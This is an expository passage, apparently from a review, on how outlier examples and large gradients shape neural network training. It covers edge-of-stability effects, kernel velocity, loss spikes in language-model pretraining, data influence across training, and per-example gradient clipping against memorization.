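Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiments show that paired groups with large gradients exist and that their losses move in opposite directions. They conjecture that these groups cause the edge of stability, and their explanation of Adam is also a conjecture. Their method of choosing images would find those with the most unstable losses whatever caused the instability. They did not retrain without the groups, and even that test could be hard to interpret, because they saw the pattern for many signals at once and another pair might replace the one removed.

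### Which outliers benefit from instability

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that directly changed the stability of training. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the class boundary, mislabeled images, and images whose pixel values they had shifted far from the rest of their class.

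When training reached the edge of stability, the researchers copied the network and halved the copy's step size, which returned it to the stable range. They compared the two networks at points where the step size times the number of steps was equal. Instability sped up learning on some examples and slowed it on others. The loss on both kinds of outlier fell faster in the original network, which stayed at the edge, while the loss on typical and boundary images fell faster in the copy.

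Being unusual was not enough for a group to benefit; its gradient also had to align with the direction of highest curvature and stay large. Kwag and colleagues tested each condition separately. When they shifted images by the same distance but in random directions, the gradients no longer aligned with the direction of highest curvature and the advantage mostly disappeared.

The first experiments used squared error. Later ones tested the second condition with cross-entropy, under which an image's gradient nearly vanishes once the network classifies it confidently. With this loss, the shifted images lost their advantage and only the mislabeled images still benefited from the instability. Large steps then helped the network fit wrong labels faster.

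The shifted images were artificial, and some had pixel values that no real image could have. Among the unaltered images, distance from the class average had a rank correlation of 0.39 with alignment at the edge of stability, compared with −0.11 earlier in training. The networks were small and trained on all their data at every step, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. The comparison also measures how quickly each group's own loss falls, so it doesn't show how the outliers affect predictions for other images.

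### How fast the network's features change

Paul and colleagues studied how much hard and easy images change the features a network uses. They sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N, their error score for pruning, and took groups of 100 images with neighboring scores. For each pair of images in a group, they computed the dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs. These measure how much a small change to the network's weights that alters the output for one image would also alter the output for the other.

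The results form a matrix $K$, known as the neural tangent kernel. It changes as the network learns new features, and the kernel velocity measures how much it changes from one epoch to the next:

$$v_t = 1 - \frac{\langle K_t, K_{t+1}\rangle}{\|K_t\|\,\|K_{t+1}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine between the two matrices, so the velocity is zero if the matrix has only changed in scale.

Images with higher error scores had higher velocities, both early and late in training. But when 10 percent of the labels were random, the velocity dropped sharply for the images with the very highest scores. Paul and colleagues suggest that training actively adjusts the network to fit hard images but may stop doing so for the very hardest, which could be unrepresentative or mislabeled.

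The drop may have another explanation, because the matrix depends on the images and the network but not directly on the labels. An ordinary picture of a cat labeled "truck" has one of the highest error scores, but its features may change as slowly as those of other ordinary cat pictures. The drop could then occur even if the network never stopped fitting such pictures. The velocity also measures how the network's treatment of a group of images changes, not which images caused the change. The velocity is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem for the paper's conclusion that hard examples drive the learning of features.

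Paul and colleagues also made two copies of a partly trained network, finished training them with different random batches, and measured how much the error rose along the straight line between the two sets of final parameters. The error barely rises if both copies have reached the same kind of solution. On the 1,000 images with the lowest scores, it barely rose even when they made the copies very early in training, but on the 1,000 with the highest scores, it still rose when they made the copies much later. The order of the data can therefore affect what a network learns about hard images until later in training, which is another reason the effect of a single outlier may differ between training runs.

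### Loss spikes

The loss of a large language model sometimes jumps suddenly during training. An obvious possible cause is the batch of text processed just before the jump. Google's developers saw roughly 20 such spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it.

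Skipping the data prevented the spike, but when the PaLM team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike either. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites this kind of replay as evidence that problematic examples alone cannot explain spikes. In its own experiments, fast spikes were very sensitive to individual tokens and their context, which determined exactly when the spike came. But skipping the batch postponed the failure by only a few steps, because the model was already close to failing.

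The optimizer's state can create this fragility. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. If the average keeps 99.9 percent of its value at each step, parameters whose gradients are almost zero for 1,000 steps have their averages fall to 37 percent of the starting value. The next ordinary gradient produces a step about 1.6 times as large as before, which may be too large to be stable.

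*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that gradients in certain layers of a 187-million-parameter language model shrank before a loss spike. A search for large gradients during that period would have found nothing unusual in those layers. Spikes became rarer when Adam's running average of squared gradients was made to respond faster to new gradients.

The overall gradient norm is also a poor warning sign. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, found that the norm was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. Spikes also occurred well into training. In the six runs that kept the step size at its peak for most of training, 33 to 57 percent of spikes came after the first 40 percent of the run.

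If spikes come from a combination of data and model state, there is no need to discard the data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, describes skipping the update when a spike occurs and putting the same data back into later batches at random. This reduced the harm from spikes and improved benchmark results.

Some data causes spikes more directly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the beginning of training to abnormally repetitive text, such as a single token repeated through the whole context. But a batch in the PaLM replays could have a very high influence score when computed just before the spike and an ordinary score at another checkpoint. The high score would correctly describe the batch's effect on the model at that moment, but it would not show that training without the batch would have led to a better model.

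### Influence at different stages of pretraining

Model state also matters when training goes smoothly. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured which texts moved a model toward the parameters it had at the end of training. If $\theta_t$ are the current parameters, $\theta^*$ the final ones and $\Delta$ the change from one batch, the batch's contribution is the reduction in squared distance:

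$$\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^*-\theta_t-\Delta\|^2 = 2\,\Delta\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t) - \|\Delta\|^2$$

The last term penalizes long steps. Suppose the final parameters are 10 units away and a step has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction toward them. A step of length 1 contributes 2 − 1 = 1, but a step of length 3 contributes 6 − 9 = −3, because it moves the model too far sideways. A large gradient can make a helpful step harmful by this measure. Nishida and colleagues divided each batch's contribution among its examples and estimated the results from saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models.

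In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, texts about science and computers made up a large share of the lowest 5 percent of contributions in the first half of training. Later their share fell, and literature became more common in this group. Texts with high perplexity, which are harder to predict, contributed most in the middle of training. With contributions rescaled to be positive, the hardest fifth then accounted for about 25 percent of the total, up from about 20 percent at the start, while the easiest fifth fell from about 20 to 15 percent. Examples that moved the model away from its final parameters were rare at first but made up 8 to 10 percent near the end.

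The shift from literature to science was broadly similar across most of the models, but the top 5 percent of contributions did not follow the same pattern at every model size. The ranking also depends heavily on which training step is the target. When Nishida and colleagues used the parameters at step 30,000 instead of step 143,000, the new ranking's correlation with the original averaged −0.55. Texts that move a model toward its final parameters may therefore move it away from those at an earlier step.

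The study shows that a text's estimated contribution can depend on when the model is trained on it, which an estimate from a single checkpoint would not reveal. The study did not measure gradient norms or the effect of retraining without the texts, so we can't tell from it whether the outliers themselves changed.

### Capping each example's gradient

Per-example clipping intervenes on the gradient norm itself. Before averaging a batch, it shortens any gradient longer than a limit $S$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

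$$g \;\leftarrow\; g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\, \frac{S}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 57 to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. If large gradients cause memorization, clipping should prevent it.

Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023) tested this in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, using speech recognition models with 300 and 600 million parameters. They added recordings to the training data in which a computer-generated voice read random words, sped up to four times normal speed. A model that had never trained on such recordings could hardly transcribe any of them, so an accurate transcription meant that the model had memorized the recording.

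Exposure measures how well the model transcribes a planted recording compared with 20,000 similar recordings that were not in its training data. It is about 14.3 if the model transcribes the planted recording better than all the others and 1 if the planted recording ranks in the middle. Without clipping, the larger model's exposure was almost always at the maximum for recordings that appeared 16 times in the training data. With clipping, exposure was around 1 for every recording, however often it appeared.

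Because the training added no noise, the result is fairly direct evidence that the models needed the large gradients to memorize these recordings, at least within 20,000 training steps. The word error rate rose from 4.44 to 4.95 percent for the smaller model and from 4.00 to 4.09 percent for the larger one. Clipping the average gradient of four recordings at a time reduced memorization nearly as much, and the larger model's error rate fell to 3.87 percent.

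Clipping can also slow learning about rare groups, whose gradients tend to be large because the model has seen few examples of them. Most evidence for this comes from differentially private training, which clips gradients and then adds random noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that such training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare kinds of animal. Those comparisons can't separate the effect of clipping from that of the noise.

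An experiment on MNIST reduced the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. At the start of ordinary training, the average gradient for the rare digit had a norm of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits.

| Training | Accuracy on the rare digit |
|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the rare digit by 4 points, and clipping with noise lowered it by 20. The rare digit's unclipped gradients were large enough to outweigh much of the noise, but clipping shrank them, so the network learned the digit poorly. With both clipping and noise, accuracy on common digits fell only from 99 to 98 percent. The rare examples' large gradients therefore had a real and useful effect, but the full drop under private training is much larger than the drop from clipping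 by itself.

In *Revisit Micro-batch Clipping*, Wang (2024) divided each batch into small groups, averaged the gradients in each group and shortened every average to the length of the shortest one. With groups of one, each example has equal weight, as in normalized influence. Giving each example equal weight raised the word error rate on noisy speech from 3.99 to 4.86 percent, probably because a recording the model already transcribes well then counts as much as one it gets wrong. Groups of four lowered the error rate by 4.8 percent relative to ordinary training.

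Wang attributes the improvement to "draggers", examples whose large gradients point in directions unrelated to the rest and slow training down. But examples from a small dataset can have the same kind of gradients when a model trains on several datasets together. When Wang fine-tuned a language model on eight language tasks at once, the method raised accuracy on the largest task (101,000 examples) from 83.9 to 84.3 percent but lowered it on smaller ones. Wang therefore advises against using the method on unbalanced mixtures of data.
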